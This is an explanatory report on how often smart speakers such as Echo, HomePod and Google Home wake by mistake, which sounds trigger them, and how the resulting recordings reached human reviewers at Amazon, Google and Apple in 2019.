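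The studies also used different audio, with no English-language series in common. The HomePod was triggered only twice in the 120 hours of television that Schönherr and colleagues played, so television in general was not the cause. But particular scripts can matter a great deal. In Boston the HomePod's rate reached 0.58 an hour during *Greenleaf*, a drama about a family that runs a church.

Apple may also have improved the detector between the two studies. Schönherr and colleagues tested a HomePod with software version 13.4.8, while Dubois and colleagues had finished their tests by February 2020. Neither team tested an old and a new version on the same audio, so their results don't show how much of the difference an update would explain.

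Amazon's wake words also ranked differently in the two studies. In the Boston study, "Echo" caused the most false activations on the second-generation Echo Dot, and "Alexa" did comparatively well. In the study by Schönherr and colleagues, "Alexa" was the worst of Amazon's four words, with 100 triggers, and "Echo" was the best, with 43. False activations occurred regularly in both studies, and Cortana had the most, but the results do not support a ranking of the other wake words.

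### Wake words spoken to no device

Both teams kept a separate count of activations in which someone on the recording had said the wake word. For some wake words, these were as common as false activations. Schönherr and colleagues found 67 for "Amazon", which also had 67 false activations. All but five came from the news programmes, where 13 were about fires in the Amazon rainforest and 49 about the company. During the news, the speaker responded to its real wake word five times as often as to a similar sound. "Computer" had 43 such activations, 27 of them in the *Wall Street Journal* readings, which included an article about IBM. "Echo" had nine, "Alexa" six and "Hey Siri" two.

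These cases can change how wake words compare. If they are included, as in Amazon's definition of a false wake, the total for "Amazon" doubles to 134 and overtakes the total for "Alexa", which rises only from 100 to 106.

Schönherr and colleagues started from activations, so they could not tell how often someone said "Amazon" and the speaker did not activate. Dubois and colleagues could work this out by searching the subtitles. Characters said "computer" 60 times, and 12 of these set off a speaker. "Amazon" set one off three times out of four, and "Echo" never did in four uses. None of the other wake words appeared in the subtitles.

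The speakers may have ignored "computer" because it was out of context, as the team suspected, or missed it because of background music or unclear speech. The count alone is not enough to tell which. Either way, how often a word occurs in conversation is a poor predictor of how many activations it will cause.

### Television compared with household talk

Some features of television probably raise the rate. The 12 series averaged 131 words a minute, counting pauses, and played without a break. They also had hundreds of different voices, which Dubois and colleagues describe as an extreme case of a device with many users. All the speakers had just been reset to factory settings. When the team replayed the clips in early 2020, the Echo Dots responded to some of them much less often, which may mean that Amazon's system adapts to the sounds around it. If so, a speaker that has been in a home for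 a year might activate by mistake less often than a new one.

Other features probably lower the rate. Actors usually speak clearly into good microphones, while people at home mumble, interrupt each other and talk from the next room. Dubois and colleagues found that indistinct speech was more likely to set off a speaker.

Schönherr and colleagues played a 24-hour sample of the dinner-party recordings. Each party had four people, and microphones around the home picked up their conversation and the natural background noise. The table compares this sample with their 120 hours of television. Both rates are calculated as if every trigger had worked both times it was played.

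| Wake word | Triggers per hour, television series | Triggers per hour, dinner parties | Number of triggers at dinner parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cortana" | 0.78 | 0.04 | 1 |
| "Amazon" | 0.32 | 0.42 | 10 |
| "Alexa" | 0.26 | 0.04 | 1 |
| "Computer" | 0.26 | 0.13 | 3 |
| "Echo" | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| "OK Google" or "Hey Google" | 0.03 | 0.29 | 7 |
| "Hey Siri" | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1 |

The six wake words other than Cortana together had nearly the same trigger rate on television (1.03 an hour) as at the dinner parties (0.92). But the rates of individual speakers differed greatly between the two settings. Google's was more than ten times as high at the dinner parties, while Cortana's was close to zero there. Schönherr and colleagues attribute the lower overall number at the parties to fewer spoken words, but that cannot explain why Google's rate rose.

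With so few triggers, a phrase that one guest often repeated could change a result. Still, the comparison suggests that tests with television audio give roughly the right rate of false activations for a group of smart speakers, but may be badly wrong for any one of them. The dinner party recordings are also an imperfect substitute for live talk, because they were played through a loudspeaker.

### What owners found in their own recordings

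A more direct way to measure false activations in real homes is to ask owners to listen to what their speakers have saved. Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, did this with 116 Americans in February 2019. About two-thirds owned an Alexa device and the rest a Google one. Each participant installed a browser extension that played five randomly chosen recordings from their account. The researchers never heard the recordings and relied on the owners' answers.

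The owners classified 1.7% of the recordings as television, music or other recorded sound, and 2.9% as noise or gibberish. In 6.3% of the remaining recordings, they said the person speaking had not been addressing the assistant. Altogether, more than 10% of the recordings were unintentional.

This share leaves out many mistakes. The extension skipped recordings that the assistant had already marked as invalid, for example with the label "interaction not intended for Alexa", so the owners heard only those that the company's system had accepted as genuine requests. People who worry about privacy may also have been less willing to install the extension.

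Not every unintentional recording was a false activation in the strict sense. One participant's Echo activated during visits from a friend named Alexa, because somebody had said the wake word. Another 15% of the recordings contained only the wake word, and some of those may have been accidents that the owners did not report as such.

Participants in the study had owned their device for a median of 14 months, and the extension retrieved a median of 1,850 recordings per participant. That is about 30 recordings a week, of which about three were unintentional if the rate was one in ten. Heavy users may have had more, because the extension stopped downloading after 90 seconds and so missed the oldest recordings of about a quarter of the participants.

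Surveys of owners are weaker evidence, because owners can report only the activations they notice and may overestimate how often disruptive ones happen, such as an assistant interrupting dinner. According to Voicebot's *Voice Assistants Very Prone to Accidentally Waking Up* (2020), nearly half of the smart speaker owners in a survey from late 2018 said they accidentally woke their assistant at least once a week, and 28.5% said they did so daily. The daily figure was 34% for Alexa and 24% for Google Assistant.

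### Illustrative calculation: one home with an Echo Dot

The laboratory rates can be converted into an estimate for a single home, using four assumptions:

- The home has one Echo Dot, set to "Alexa".
- For four hours a day, people are talking or a television is on within range of it.
- During those hours it has between 0.16 and 0.32 false activations an hour, as in the tests by Schönherr and colleagues. At other times it has none.
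- Amazon's servers reject half of the false activations.

The speaker's light then comes on by mistake

4 × 0.16 = 0.64 to 4 × 0.32 = 1.28 times a day,

or about 4 to 9 times a week. Amazon's servers accept half of these as genuine, which leaves roughly 2 to 4 a week, or between about 115 and 235 a year.

The figure of about three a week from the owners' recordings falls within this range, and it also covers only cases that the company's system had accepted. The two very different methods give similar results partly by luck. The four hours are a guess, and doubling them doubles the estimate. The owners' recordings also included Google devices and activations by people who had said the wake word.

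The estimate for a HomePod in the same home would be far less certain. Its light would come on by mistake about once every two and a half weeks at the rate from Schönherr and colleagues, but about three times every two days at the rate from Dubois and colleagues.

### Evidence from 2021 onwards

Later studies have mostly addressed different questions. *Exploring accidental triggers of smart speakers* (Schönherr, Golla and colleagues, 2022) is a journal version of the 2020 work, again with 11 speakers from eight manufacturers. It describes a public collection of more than 350 verified triggers, compared with more than 1,000 in the 2020 version. The earlier collection may have included many synthetic words that the team generated to test the speakers, so the smaller number does not necessarily mean the counts from everyday audio were too high.

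In *Effects of Prosodic Variations on Accidental Triggers of a commercial Voice Assistant*, Siegert (2021) used human voices to test 89 words and phrases that Schönherr and colleagues had found could activate Amazon's speakers when spoken by synthetic voices. Over the internet, 76 volunteers supplied 5,251 usable recordings of the phrases. When Siegert played these to a third-generation Echo Dot, only 150 activated it, or about 3%.

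The volunteers were saying phrases chosen because they sound like a wake word, so this rate doesn't apply to everyday life. Most were not native English speakers, and they said each phrase on its own, outside of conversation. But the result shows that a long list of risky phrases need not mean frequent false activations, because even a phrase that has set off a speaker before will usually fail to do so in another person's voice.

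Deliberate attacks can activate voice assistants much more reliably than ordinary conversation does. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) covers tests in which a search program generated nonsense words that sounded like wake words and a synthetic male voice read them aloud. The most effective words activated an Echo, a Google Home and Apple's Siri every time, and Samsung's Bixby 70% of the time. These rates measure how well the search worked, and ordinary conversation would rarely contain such sounds.

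Engineers still publish error rates for newer detectors, but usually for research models or for a threshold chosen in advance. Yandex's engineers, for instance, compared their detectors at 0.1 false activations an hour, but that figure doesn't measure how often a Yandex speaker activates by mistake in someone's home.

Both main studies measured everyday rates of false activation on speakers that predate Alexa+ and Gemini for Home. Newer detectors may make fewer mistakes with the wake word, but features that let people continue without repeating it create errors that neither study counted. A fair comparison would require playing the same audio to old and new devices and counting both kinds of error.

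## Which sounds cause false activations, and can they be predicted?

Nearly all known triggers are stretches of speech, and many share several sounds with the wake word. But resemblance to the wake word predicts false activations poorly. Most phrases that sound a little like "Alexa" don't activate an Echo, and a phrase that has activated one often won't do so the next time.

### What the triggers sound like

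Many of the triggers that Schönherr and colleagues found were phrases that sound like the wake word, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa" or "a city" for "Hey Siri". The similar sounds often span more than one word, because the detector scores a sequence of sounds without information about where each word ends. The table gives examples from the two main studies and from the project website of Schönherr, Golla and colleagues.

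| Wake word | Examples of triggers |
|---|---|
| "Alexa" | "a lesson", "election", "unacceptable", "I care about" |
| "Computer" | "commuter", "Peter", "Utah", "nuclear accident" |
| "Echo" | "tobacco", "head coach", "Eddard" |
| "Amazon" | "and the zone", "life goes on", "I'm sorry" |
| "OK Google" or "Hey Google" | "OK, cool", "maybe I don't like the cold" |
| "Hey Siri" | "a city", "Hey Jerry", "I'm sorry" |
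| "Cortana" | "Montana", "quartet", "take a break" |

Several of these are names. Schönherr and colleagues suggest that names such as "Eddard", a character in *Game of Thrones*, were rare or missing in the training recordings. If so, training would have done little to lower their scores.

Unclear and foreign speech forms another group of triggers, which in *Game of Thrones* included lines in Dothraki, a language invented for the series. When Dubois and colleagues listened to samples from the programmes with the most false activations, they noticed heavy accents, low voices and singing.

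Sounds other than speech hardly ever activated the speakers. Schönherr and colleagues report only two cases, a ringing phone in *New Girl* that activated the speaker set to the wake word "Amazon" and a car horn in *The Simpsons* that activated the one set to "Alexa".

Dubois and colleagues searched the subtitles for patterns in the triggers that had worked at least three times. For "Hey Siri", they found a word rhyming with "hey" or "hi", then an "s", "f" or "th" sound and an "ee" or short "i". For "Echo", they found a vowel followed by a "k" or "g". Much ordinary English fits these patterns. "I'm sorry" appears in their lists for both "Hey Siri" and "Amazon", and television characters must say it far more often than either speaker responded. The researchers often couldn't set off the device by reading the line aloud, so the actor's voice, the background music and the room's acoustics evidently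 mattered too.

### Measuring the distance from a wake word

Schönherr and colleagues tried to turn resemblance into a number. They started from a pronouncing dictionary, which spells out more than 130,000 English words as sequences of phones, the smallest units of speech sound. They then calculated an edit distance, which measures how much one sequence has to change to become another:

L = (s·S + d·D + i·I) / N

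S is the number of phones in the wake word that the other phrase replaces with different ones, D is the number it leaves out, and I is the number it adds. N is the number of phones in the wake word. The weights s, d and i set how much each kind of change counts. If all three are 1, the formula gives the number of changes per phone in the wake word.

In the dictionary's notation, "Alexa" is AH-L-EH-K-S-AH and "a lesson" is AH-L-EH-S-AH-N. Turning the first into the second takes one deletion (K) and one insertion (the final N), so the unweighted distance is

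(1 + 1) / 6 = 0.33.

The weights that best fitted the team's data were s = 1.46, d = 1.30 and i = 0.24. With these, the distance becomes

(1.30 + 0.24) / 6 = 0.26.

An extra sound therefore counts less than a fifth as much as a missing one. This makes sense for a detector that looks for the wake word's sounds in the right order. It can find them all even if other sounds come between or after them, but a missing sound lowers the score.

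The same calculation puts "a letter" (AH-L-EH-T-ER) much further from "Alexa", at 0.50 unweighted and 0.70 weighted, because it has two substitutions and a deletion. Yet both the Echo and Amazon's servers misidentified it as the wake word. One reason for the mismatch may be that the three weights treat all substitutions alike, although the final vowel of "letter" is fairly close to that of "Alexa".

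The team's advanced version corrects for this by giving each phone its own weights. To find the weight for leaving out a vowel, for example, they had a synthetic voice say "little" and gave a speech recogniser a transcript without the second vowel. They measured how much worse this transcript fitted the sound, and averaged the result over 100 words in ten voices. They estimated the weights for substitutions and insertions similarly.

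### How well the distance predicts triggers

To test the formula, Schönherr and colleagues played 50,000 English words to the speakers, each in ten synthetic voices. They counted a word as a trigger if it activated a speaker in at least one voice, and recorded 826 triggers. They then kept only the triggers that at least one choice of the formula's three weights would place among the 500 words closest to the wake word. Only 255 of the 826 qualified, so the formula's measure of phonetic similarity left more than two-thirds of the triggers unexplained.

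For the remaining triggers, the team fitted the weights on eight wake words and tested them on the ninth, repeating this for each wake word. The table shows how many of the 100 nearest words were triggers.

| Wake word | Triggers that fitted the model | Found in nearest 100, unweighted | Found in nearest 100, advanced version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Computer" | 75 | 17 | 32 |
| "Alexa" | 52 | 9 | 24 |
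| "Cortana" | 45 | 13 | 10 |
| "Hey Cortana" | 38 | 9 | 6 |
| "Echo" | 23 | 4 | 12 |
| "Amazon" | 12 | 1 | 7 |
| "Hey Siri" | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| "OK Google" | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "Hey Google" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For "Computer", 32 of the nearest 100 words activated the speaker. A random 100 words would have contained one or two triggers for all the speakers combined, so the formula is very useful for listing likely triggers. It is much less useful for judging a particular word, since the other 68 words near "Computer" did not activate the speaker in any of the ten voices, and 43 of the 75 triggers were outside the nearest 100. For Microsoft's wake words, the added weights made the predictions worse.

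Isolated dictionary words are also an artificial test, so the team took single words and sequences of two or three words from transcripts of the dinner-party recordings. They synthesised the 100 of each length that were nearest to each wake word, 2,700 in all. Of these, 132 (about 5%) triggered a speaker. For example, the speaker set to "Alexa" responded to "all acts of", and the HomePod responded to "my cereal".

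*LeakyPick* (2020) describes a device for detecting when household gadgets transmit audio, and includes a similar experiment. A synthetic voice from Google read dictionary words, mostly with five or six speech sounds, to an Echo Dot set to respond to "Alexa". The Echo Dot responded to 89 of the words across several rounds. In the last round, each word was played ten times. "Mixer", "elixir" and "barranca" activated the device every time, while "Alexa" itself activated it nine times.

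*LeakyPick* found that 52 of the 89 words had an edit distance of at least three from "Alexa", and takes this as evidence that very different words can activate the assistant. Some of that distance only reflects length, because the measure counts every extra sound as a full change. "Electrotelegraphic" therefore scores as distant even though it begins much like "Alexa". It would be closer under Schönherr and colleagues' measure, which gives insertions less weight. But length does not explain why "barranca" is so far from "Alexa". Some of the words also activated the assistant only when spoken by Google's synthetic voice, not by a person.

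Other evidence suggests that a sound matching only part of a wake word can activate an assistant. According to a press release carried by idw, a German science news service, researchers generated more than 960 triggers in English and Chinese and found that a small phonetic section of the word largely determined whether the detector accepted it. An edit distance would miss this because it averages over the whole wake word. Attackers can also use such searches, and *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* found that "Alexa" was the easiest to imitate of the wake words it tested.

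None of these distances accounts for how often people say a phrase, although a common phrase that occasionally triggers an assistant may cause more false activations than a rare one that always does. *A Theoretical Framework for Acoustic Neighbor Embeddings* (2024) combines similarity in sound with frequency. Its model converts the spelling of each word into a list of 64 numbers, so that words that sound alike have similar lists. It then uses these lists, and a language model's estimates of how likely each word is, to calculate the expected confusion between a wake word and the entire vocabulary. The paper ranks five hypothetical wake words by this measure, but two of them changed places under some settings when the calculation used a second version of the model. The paper also notes that a real detector's performance depends greatly on its structure and training.

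### Why the collection of triggers shrank

In the abstract of their 2022 journal version, Schönherr and colleagues do not explain why the public collection shrank from more than 1,000 triggers to more than 350.

The triggers that the 2020 version lists for recorded audio add up to just over 1,000, counting the German and Chinese programmes and some extra audiobook samples, so the larger number can be reached without synthetic words. elektroniknet's *Smart home* likewise describes the 1,000 as an initial list compiled from how the speakers responded to the audio. About 440 of those triggers activated the Invoke. The team may have dropped that speaker's triggers, or kept only those that worked repeatedly, but these are guesses.

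Siegert, who used the team's data in 2021, describes a set of 132 English triggers. This third number refers to something different from the other two, and exactly matches the number of synthesised phrases from the dinner-party transcripts that activated an assistant.

### Why the same clip works only some of the time

The two main studies seem to disagree about how repeatable false activations are. On every device that Dubois and colleagues tested, most triggers activated the device in fewer than a quarter of the plays. Even on the most consistent device, the Google Home Mini, only 21% worked in more than three-quarters. Schönherr and colleagues found that about 75% of the triggers for Amazon and Google speakers worked at least four times out of ten, though those for Apple and Microsoft were less reliable.

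A clip can activate a speaker on some plays but not others because its score is close to the threshold. Suppose that noise and timing shift a clip's score slightly on each play, with a standard deviation of 0.03. With the Echo's threshold of 0.57, a clip that averages 0.50 would pass about 1% of the time, one that averages 0.54 would pass 16% of the time, and one that averages 0.60 would pass 84% of the time. Ordinary speech seldom scores high, so there are probably many more clips slightly below the threshold than above it. Each has only a small chance of activating the speaker, but together they can cause most of the false activations in a long test.

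The studies disagree partly because Schönherr and colleagues verified triggers more strictly, which removed many of the least reliable ones before anyone calculated how reliable the rest were. Dubois and colleagues kept lines that failed in all ten replays, counting them as triggers that had worked once or twice in 12 plays.

To see how large this effect could be, suppose a first search finds 100 triggers, of which 25 work nearly every time and 75 work only once in 20 plays on average. Each of the unreliable triggers has a 40% chance of working at least once in ten replays. About 30 of them would therefore remain along with the 25 reliable ones, and the unreliable share would fall from 75% to 55%. For it to fall to about a quarter, as in the results for Amazon and Google, the unreliable triggers would have to work only about once in 100 plays.

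Selection therefore probably explains much of the difference, but perhaps not all of it. Dubois and colleagues ran most of the replays about three months after the first Boston rounds, so the speakers may also have changed.

### Changes over time

The Echo Dots responded less often to some of the same clips in February 2020 than in November 2019. Dubois and colleagues called a decline strong if a clip activated a speaker in more than half of the original plays but in less than a quarter of the replays. Strong declines were noticeably more common on the Echo Dots than on the other speakers. No device showed a strong increase, and most triggers on every device showed no clear trend.

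Chance would produce some of these declines. Each clip was originally played only twice, so "more than half" meant that it had worked both times. A clip that works 20% of the time has a 4% chance of working both times, and it would then seem much less effective when replayed. But this would affect every brand, so it does not explain why the Echo Dots stood out.

Dubois and colleagues suspect that Amazon's system adapts to the voices or the speech around each device. Amazon could also have updated the detection model for all customers that winter. Playing the clips to a newly reset Echo Dot in February would have helped distinguish between the two explanations. If it hadn't activated either, a general update would have been more likely.

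### Languages and regional models

Foreign speech causes false activations more consistently than any list of English phrases. *Narcos*, which has much dialogue in Spanish, had the fewest words per minute of the 12 series that Dubois and colleagues played, but the most false activations per word, at 6.2 per 10,000 words for all devices combined. This is probably because a detector learns to reject the kinds of speech in its training recordings, and the recordings for an American English model may contain little Spanish.

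Some common phrases cause false activations. Schönherr and colleagues found that the Chinese *dàgē* ("big brother") often triggered smart speakers with the wake word "Echo", and the German *am Sonntag* ("on Sunday"), which is common in weather forecasts, often triggered those with the wake word "Amazon".

The team also played the same episodes of *Modern Family* in English and in German, with Amazon's, Google's and Apple's speakers set to the matching language. False activations for "Computer" fell from nine in English to one in German, and those for "Alexa" fell from six to one. False activations for "Amazon" hardly changed, going from 12 to 13. Both the dialogue and the detection model changed with the language, so the comparison does not show which caused the drops.

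Manufacturers also use different models for the same language. The Echo that Schönherr and colleagues took apart had separate models for American and British English, and for the Echo and the smaller Echo Dot. Such differences may help explain why Dubois and colleagues got different results in Boston and London. Some triggers don't work every time, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If that were the only cause, nearly all of the HomePod's nine most reliable Boston triggers should have worked at least once in two London rounds, yet no speaker had more than five triggers in common between the cities. The remaining possible explanations are the models and the acoustics of the two rooms.

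### Men's and women's voices, accents and intonation

Men's and women's voices also caused similar numbers of false activations in tests that included wake words other than "Alexa". In the audiobook tests by Schönherr and colleagues, the seven English-language smart speakers together had 95 false activations with women reading and 96 with men. Siegert also found no effect of sex when volunteers recorded phrases that had caused false activations in synthetic voices. These results do not show whether the devices miss the wake word equally often for men and women.

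The evidence on accents is weaker. Dubois and colleagues noticed that some triggers were heavily accented speech, but they did not measure how much accented speech the programmes contained, so they could not tell whether it caused more than its share of false activations. Siegert's 76 volunteers had 13 native languages, and no language group stood out. With so few people per language and only 150 activations, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

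Siegert found large differences between individuals. The recordings of 22 volunteers never activated the Echo Dot, while some people's activated it up to eight times. Speaking rate, recording quality and age did not explain this, but intonation might. The pitch rose in the recordings of "collects" that activated the device and fell in those that did not. The volunteers who never activated it also varied their pitch less. Siegert had expected the opposite, because people are usually thought to speak to machines in a flatter voice.

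The result is only suggestive. The volunteers with one or two activations, whose pitch varied most, were 19 women and 10 men. Siegert measured pitch in hertz, and higher voices cover a wider range in hertz even when the melody is the same, so the mix of voices may explain part of the apparent effect of intonation. The volunteers also said each phrase in isolation, whereas in conversation the surrounding words change a phrase's melody and how clearly people pronounce it.

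## What was recorded, and who heard it?

A false activation usually sends a company a few seconds of sound, about a sentence of conversation. In 2019, journalists revealed that workers for Amazon, Google and Apple listened to samples of the assistants' recordings, including family rows, bedroom conversations and medical details. Google and Apple apologised and limited human review of audio to users who had agreed to it, but both can still keep the text of what people said.

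### How many seconds leave the house

Schönherr and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, having decrypted the traffic of a first-generation Echo. Each upload began with about half a second of sound from before the supposed wake word, which itself took roughly another second. If Amazon's servers rejected the activation, the light went off one to two seconds after coming on, and by then the Echo had sent at least one or two seconds of audio. If the servers wrongly accepted it, the upload could easily last ten seconds or more.

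A rejected activation captures little beyond the phrase that caused it and perhaps a word before that, while an accepted one also captures whatever people say next.

Dubois and colleagues timed how long each speaker's light stayed on during false activations. In Boston, the longest medians were 4 seconds, for the HomePod and for the second-generation Echo Dot set to "Alexa" or "Computer". A quarter of the HomePod's false activations lasted at least 7 seconds, and a tenth lasted at least 10. A tenth lasted at least 9 seconds on the Google Home Mini and at least 8 on the second-generation Echo Dot set to "Echo". The London speakers had shorter maximum durations, but they also had fewer false activations, and so fewer chances of a long one.

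The time a smart speaker's light stays on is only a rough guide to how much audio the device sends. An Echo's light stays on while the device speaks its answer, after the upload has stopped, but the upload also includes the half-second of audio before the light came on.

At the average pace of the television series in that study, 4 seconds contain about 9 words and 10 seconds about 22. Nine words can include a name and a diagnosis, but a stranger often couldn't tell from them what the conversation is about.

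False activations send little audio over a year, though the owner can't choose what is sent. The earlier estimate was that Amazon's servers accept 115 to 235 false activations a year from a home with one Echo Dot. If each sent ten seconds of audio, the total would be 19 to 39 minutes a year, less than a two-thousandth of the talk and television within the device's range.

### Whether owners could tell

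An owner can notice a false activation from the light on the device and, for some brands, from a log in the online account. Dubois and colleagues compared the two for the Amazon and Google speakers. Depending on the device, between 96.4% and 99.3% of false activations both turned on the light and appeared in the log. Four activations lit up a speaker but were missing from the log, and one was in the log although the camera had not recorded a light. The team checked the video and could not explain the mismatches, but considered them too rare to suggest a significant risk of hidden recording.

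They also checked the lights against network traffic, which was encrypted, so they had to judge by volume alone. They left each speaker idle for a week and noted its largest one-second burst of data. Then they asked it a simple question, such as "What is the capital of Italy?", at least 135 times, and noted the smallest peak that a question produced. They set the threshold for detecting an upload halfway between the two. For the Google Home Mini, the largest idle burst was 41.7 kilobytes a second and the smallest question peak was 50.5, so the threshold was

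(41.7 + 50.5) / 2 = 46.1 kilobytes a second.

On the Home Mini, every false activation that the camera recorded also produced a burst above the threshold. The share was 97.6% for the third-generation Echo Dots, 94.6% for the second generation and 81.0% for the Invoke. The method failed on the HomePod because its bursts reached 145.9 kilobytes a second when it was idle, while a question sometimes produced only 6.9. Apple offered no log either, so the study had no independent check on the HomePod's light.

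The evidence is better for the Echo, whose traffic was decrypted, and Schönherr and colleagues call its light a trustworthy indicator. The Xiaomi speaker seemed to upload near misses without lighting up, but they did not decrypt its traffic, so they could not confirm what it sent.

The Echo also uploaded data other than audio. To avoid responding to advertisements, it compared incoming sound with about 50 acoustic fingerprints, which are compact numerical summaries of known recordings, mostly current commercials for Amazon products. The device periodically reported the matches to Amazon. Schönherr and colleagues warn that Amazon could combine these reports with matches on its servers to build a profile of what a household watches.

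A light helps only someone who is looking at it, so the log matters more to a person who was in the next room. The companies' logs differed considerably in 2020. Schönherr and colleagues requested their own data from four of the companies.

| Company | Access to recordings | Activations rejected by the server visible | Stated retention in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes, marked as not intended for Alexa | 3 or 18 months, at the owner's choice |
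| Google | Yes | Yes | 3 or 18 months, at the owner's choice |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | "As long as necessary" |
| Apple | No, but owners could have everything deleted | No | Up to 24 months, under a random identifier |

Apple's use of a random identifier protects owners from having recordings linked to their names, but it also meant that they could not check what their HomePod had recorded. Visitors could not check what any brand of device had recorded, because the log belongs to the owner's account.

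### Amazon's reviewers

Bloomberg published the first of the three 2019 disclosures in April, and the South China Morning Post also ran it, as *Amazon confirms it is listening to “extremely small sample” of what you tell Alexa*. Seven people who had worked on Amazon's review programme described it to Bloomberg. Thousands of employees and contractors, in places including Boston, Costa Rica, India and Romania, transcribed and annotated recordings to train the software. Two workers in Bucharest said each reviewer went through up to 1,000 clips in a nine-hour shift.

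*The 'Less Sexy Side' of A.I* (Newcomb, 2019) gives requests to turn off the lights or play Taylor Swift as examples of what reviewers heard. But according to Gizmodo, some workers told Bloomberg that a reviewer might hear as many as 100 recordings a day that seemed to have started without anyone saying the wake word or pressing a button. Reviewers heard a woman singing in the shower, a child screaming for help and what they believed was a sexual assault. They used internal chat rooms to get help with unclear words and to share recordings they found amusing. Amazon told workers in Romania that it was not the company's job to intervene when they heard a suspected crime.

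BuzzFeed News' *A Team At Amazon Is Listening To Echo Recordings* reports that each recording came with the customer's first name, the device's serial number and an account number.

Many more people could have listened to recordings than those whose job was to listen. Bloomberg Government's *Thirty Thousand Amazon Workers Could Access Alexa Data, FTC Says* (2023) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission counted some 30,000 Amazon workers with access to Alexa recordings between August 2018 and September 2019. Most of these workers may never have played one.

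### Google's reviewers

In July 2019, VRT NWS, the news service of the Flemish public broadcaster, published *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room*. A man who worked for a Google subcontractor had shown its journalists the system that reviewers used, and the journalists listened to more than 1,000 recordings from Google Home speakers and the Google Assistant phone app. In 153 of these, nobody had said "Okay Google". Some recordings began because a word sounded like the phrase, and others may have begun because somebody pressed the wrong button.

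The accidental recordings included bedroom conversations, parents talking to their children, heated arguments and business calls full of private information. VRT NWS also describes medical questions and searches for pornography, though many of those were presumably intentional requests to the assistant. One reviewer had to describe a recording of a woman who was clearly in distress. Reviewers had instructions to mark account numbers and passwords as sensitive, but VRT NWS's sources knew of no clear guidelines for a possible emergency.

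Google had replaced each user's name with a serial number, but the journalists still found some of the people recorded because the clips contained addresses and other details. They played the clips to the people concerned, and a couple from the town of Waasmunster immediately recognised their son and grandchild. The reviewers' work could also reveal identities, because they had to look up unfamiliar names and addresses on Google or Facebook to spell them correctly.

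Google's *More information about our processes to safeguard speech data*, its reply that month, described the disclosure as a leak by a reviewer who had broken its security rules. It said that language experts reviewed about 0.2% of all audio snippets, and that Google told them to transcribe only speech directed to Google and to leave out background conversations. VRT NWS, however, reported that reviewers wrote out "every cough and every audible comma". Google may have given this instruction without every reviewer following it. The instruction also limited only what reviewers wrote down, and they still had to hear at least part of a private conversation to recognise that nobody was talking to Google.

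### Apple's reviewers

Later in July, The Guardian reported a similar programme at Apple, citing a source with knowledge of it. Engadget's *Apple contractors frequently hear sensitive info in Siri recordings* (2019) reports that contractors who checked Siri's quality regularly heard medical information, criminal activity and "sexual encounters". They listened to less than 1% of daily activations, often for only a few seconds each. Some recordings came with data connected to the request, including contacts and locations.

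IAPP's *Former contractor offers details on listening to Siri recordings* summarises a less dramatic account that another former contractor gave to the Irish Examiner. Contractors had to get through more than 1,000 recordings a shift. Most were ordinary commands a few seconds long, with occasional personal data or pieces of conversation. The two accounts are compatible, because someone who hears 1,000 clips a day will regularly hear something intimate even if it occurs in only one clip in several hundred.

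Siri reviewers listened to accidental recordings as part of their job. The contractor said that they graded whether Siri had activated by accident, and Apple's *Improving Siri’s privacy protections* (2019) lists "did the user intend to wake Siri?" among the questions they had to answer. Engineers need such labels to measure and reduce false activations, but producing them meant that strangers listened to conversations that should have stayed private.

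### How much of the material was accidental

Up to 15% of the recordings were accidental by VRT NWS's figures. The Alexa reviewers' figures, "as many as" 100 accidental recordings out of "as many as" 1,000, suggest about 10%, but both numbers are upper limits, so their ratio is only a rough guide. When Malkin and colleagues had owners listen to recordings from their own accounts, a little over 10% were unintentional.

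The similarity is some reassurance that the leaked clips were not wildly unusual, although the samples had different biases. VRT NWS reports that Google sent out commands that its software could not easily analyse. A fragment of family conversation is more likely to be hard to analyse than a request for the weather, so this would raise the share of accidental recordings. The owners heard a random selection that excluded recordings the assistant had already marked as invalid, which would lower that share.

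Google replied that false activations happen "rarely". This is consistent with a share of 15%, because errors that are rare by the hour can still make up a seventh of all activations, as in the earlier calculation for a home with ten requests a day.

The companies' main defence was that people listened to only a very small share of the recordings. Google put its share at 0.2%, or one recording in 500. Apple said less than 0.2% of Siri requests, which is consistent with The Guardian's "less than 1%". Amazon called its share "an extremely small sample".

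What this means for one household depends on how much it had recorded. The owners in the study by Malkin and colleagues had a median of 1,850 recordings. If reviewers had picked 0.2% of them at random, they would have heard

1,850 × 0.002 = 3.7 recordings per owner.

If a tenth of those were unintentional, there were 0.37 accidental recordings per owner, or about one for every three households, over the 14 months that a typical participant had owned the device. A stranger was unlikely to have heard a particular owner's quarrel, but with millions of owners, reviewers must have heard a great many quarrels.

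Recordings also reached people other than reviewers. A contractor let VRT NWS's journalists hear the Dutch recordings, and in 2018 an Echo in Portland sent a recording of a family's conversation to one of the family's contacts.

### What the companies changed

Google paused human transcription worldwide. In September 2019 it apologised, in *Doing more to protect your privacy with the Assistant*, for not making its use of data easy to understand. Google said it did not save audio by default. Users who had chosen to save it would have to confirm that choice before reviewers could hear their recordings again, and the setting would now mention human review. Google also promised to delete most saved audio after a few months and to add more privacy filters to the review process.

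Apple suspended its programme and apologised in August 2019. It said it would resume the reviews that autumn but would no longer keep audio by default. Users could opt in to sharing their audio, and only Apple employees would listen to it. They would also "work to delete" any recording that turned out to be accidental.

Despite these promises, a former participant in the programme publicly accused Apple in May 2020 of violating fundamental rights by recording users without their consent. The OECD's *Apple's Siri AI Accused of Mass Privacy Violations by Whistleblower* (2020), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also lists a Reuters report, from the same week, that the Irish regulator had questioned Apple about the recordings.

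By 2020, Amazon customers could opt out of having their recordings stored, according to Schönherr and colleagues. Unlike Apple's new rule, this left storage on by default. Most people never change a default setting, so the difference probably affected far more recordings than any of the companies' promises about how reviewers would behave.

Google said in September 2019 that the Assistant "already immediately deletes" audio when it detects that it was activated unintentionally. But the 153 accidental recordings that VRT NWS heard had reached reviewers, so the system had evidently either failed to recognise them as accidents or not deleted them. Automatic deletion removes only the mistakes that the software can identify. It misses recordings in which the software has mistaken private conversation for a request, which are also the longest.

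### What the companies keep now

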